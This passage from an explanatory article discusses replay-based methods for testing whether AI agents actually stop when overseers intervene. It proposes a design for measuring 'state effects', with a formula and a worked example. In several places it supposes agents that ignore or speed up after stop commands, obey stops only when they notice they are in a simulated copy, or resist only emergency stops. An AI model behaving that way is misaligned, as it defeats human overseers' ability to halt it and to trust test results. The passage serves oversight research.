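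*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) explains that researchers can settle such questions with "plausible (though untestable)" assumptions. A common one is that the treatment never does harm, as in the first column. That assumption would be risky here, because replay has shown that corrections to AI agents sometimes turn successes into failures.

Using the same random numbers with and without the correction does not avoid the problem. Once the correction changes what the agent sees, the same numbers apply to different choices, so treating the two continuations as having the same luck is another assumption.

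A more cautious approach is to report a range. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) calculates the lowest and highest probabilities compatible with the data, without choosing one causal model. In the example, the probability that the correction was necessary would be reported as between 75% and 100%. The average effect can be reported as a single number, 60 points, because it is the same in both columns.

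### State effects and human overseers

The main replay studies score the final result of a task, which leaves out much of what matters for control. By that standard, the stop in run 1 had no effect, although it spared 600 records.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example of how final results can hide differences between runs. They saved 24 states of a simulated system in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times. The five copies always behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence that decided which tools would fail. When they saved that position too, every difference disappeared.

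The final grade was the same in every case, so checking only the grade would not have revealed the problem. Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed it either. A test of state effects therefore has to compare restored runs with the original.

The overseers in these studies were also programs. AI models watched the agents in *ReplayRCA*, and the clinician in the sepsis ward was simulated. The war-game experiment described earlier did measure a state effect, the position of an army, but a program gave the orders there too. These studies don't show how well a person would oversee an agent with a long log and little time to read it.

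### A proposed test of state effects

Researchers could adapt replay to measure state effects directly. The following design is a proposal, not an established method.

1. **Choose what to compare.** Before the test, the researchers list the parts of the later states that matter, such as changed records, sent messages and running helper programs. They leave out trivial differences, such as the log entry for the stop itself.
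2. **Pick random moments.** A program saves the state of the agent and its surroundings at random times while the agent still has work to do. Random timing keeps an overseer's reasons for sending a stop out of the comparison and makes the stop harder for the agent to predict.
3. **Run matched continuations.** From each saved state, the agent continues several times with a stop and several times with a neutral message, such as the time of day. A few continuations without any message would show whether restored runs behave like the original.
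4. **Measure the distance between later states.** The researchers compare the continuations after, say, ten seconds, one minute and one hour, and record the outcome separately.

Even continuations with the same message will differ somewhat, so the score should subtract this ordinary variation:

$$E_t = D_t(S, P) - \frac{D_t(S, S) + D_t(P, P)}{2}$$

$D_t(S, P)$ is the average distance at time $t$ between a continuation with the stop and one with the placebo. $D_t(S, S)$ and $D_t(P, P)$ are the average distances between two different continuations that received the same message.

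Suppose the distance is the difference in the number of overwritten records after one minute, and three continuations of each kind give these results:

| Message | Records overwritten after one minute | Average distance within the row |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 400, 410, 420 | 13 |
| Placebo | 980, 1,000, 1,000 | 13 |

The average distance between the two rows is 583, so the state effect is 583 − 13 = 570 records. An agent that ignored the stop would score about zero on average, however much its runs varied.

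Comparing outcomes at several times after the intervention would also reveal delays and relapses. If a scheduler restarted a stopped agent after five minutes, the effect of stopping it would be large after one minute but could vanish within the hour. Repeating the test from progressively later states would show when intervening can no longer prevent a particular harm.

A distance doesn't show the direction of a change, so an agent that sped up after every "stop" command could also get a high score. The researchers would need to report whether the agent obeyed the command, and to test "continue" as well as "stop", as the influence measures require. They would also need to decide how many changed records count as much as one sent message. Publishing that choice before the test would make it harder to pick a flattering one afterwards.

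Stopping an agent at random times tests how the agent responds, but not whether a person would have sent the stop command in time. To test that, researchers could show people recorded runs at normal speed, let them choose when to intervene, and then restore each run to that moment. *ReplayRCA* already does something similar with AI overseers. People in an experiment would probably pay closer attention than someone who has worked many uneventful shifts, so the results would show what overseers can do at their best.

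### Systems that nobody can restore

Replay works well for a database or a simulated shop, but nobody can restore a patient, a stock market or a customer who has already read an email to an earlier state. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) suggests that in physical settings, researchers should build a digital copy of the observed state, run the alternatives there and label the results as coming from a copy. The results apply to the real system only as far as the copy behaves like it. An agent might also notice that it is in a copy and obey stop commands there that it would ignore in the real system.

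Companies that run an agent through another firm's servers face a milder version of this problem, because they may not be able to save or repeat the model's random choices. They can still compare groups of continuations, but they can't reproduce a particular run exactly.

Where even a copy is impossible, a company could send stops to randomly chosen live runs and compare those runs with the others. This would measure the average effect of a stop without restoring anything, though it couldn't establish what any one stop did. It would also interrupt real work, and an ill-timed stop can cause damage.

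The company could add unnecessary stops to such a trial, but it couldn't responsibly withhold necessary ones, so it would learn most about how the agent responds when nothing is wrong. An agent that resists only emergency stops could pass all of these tests.
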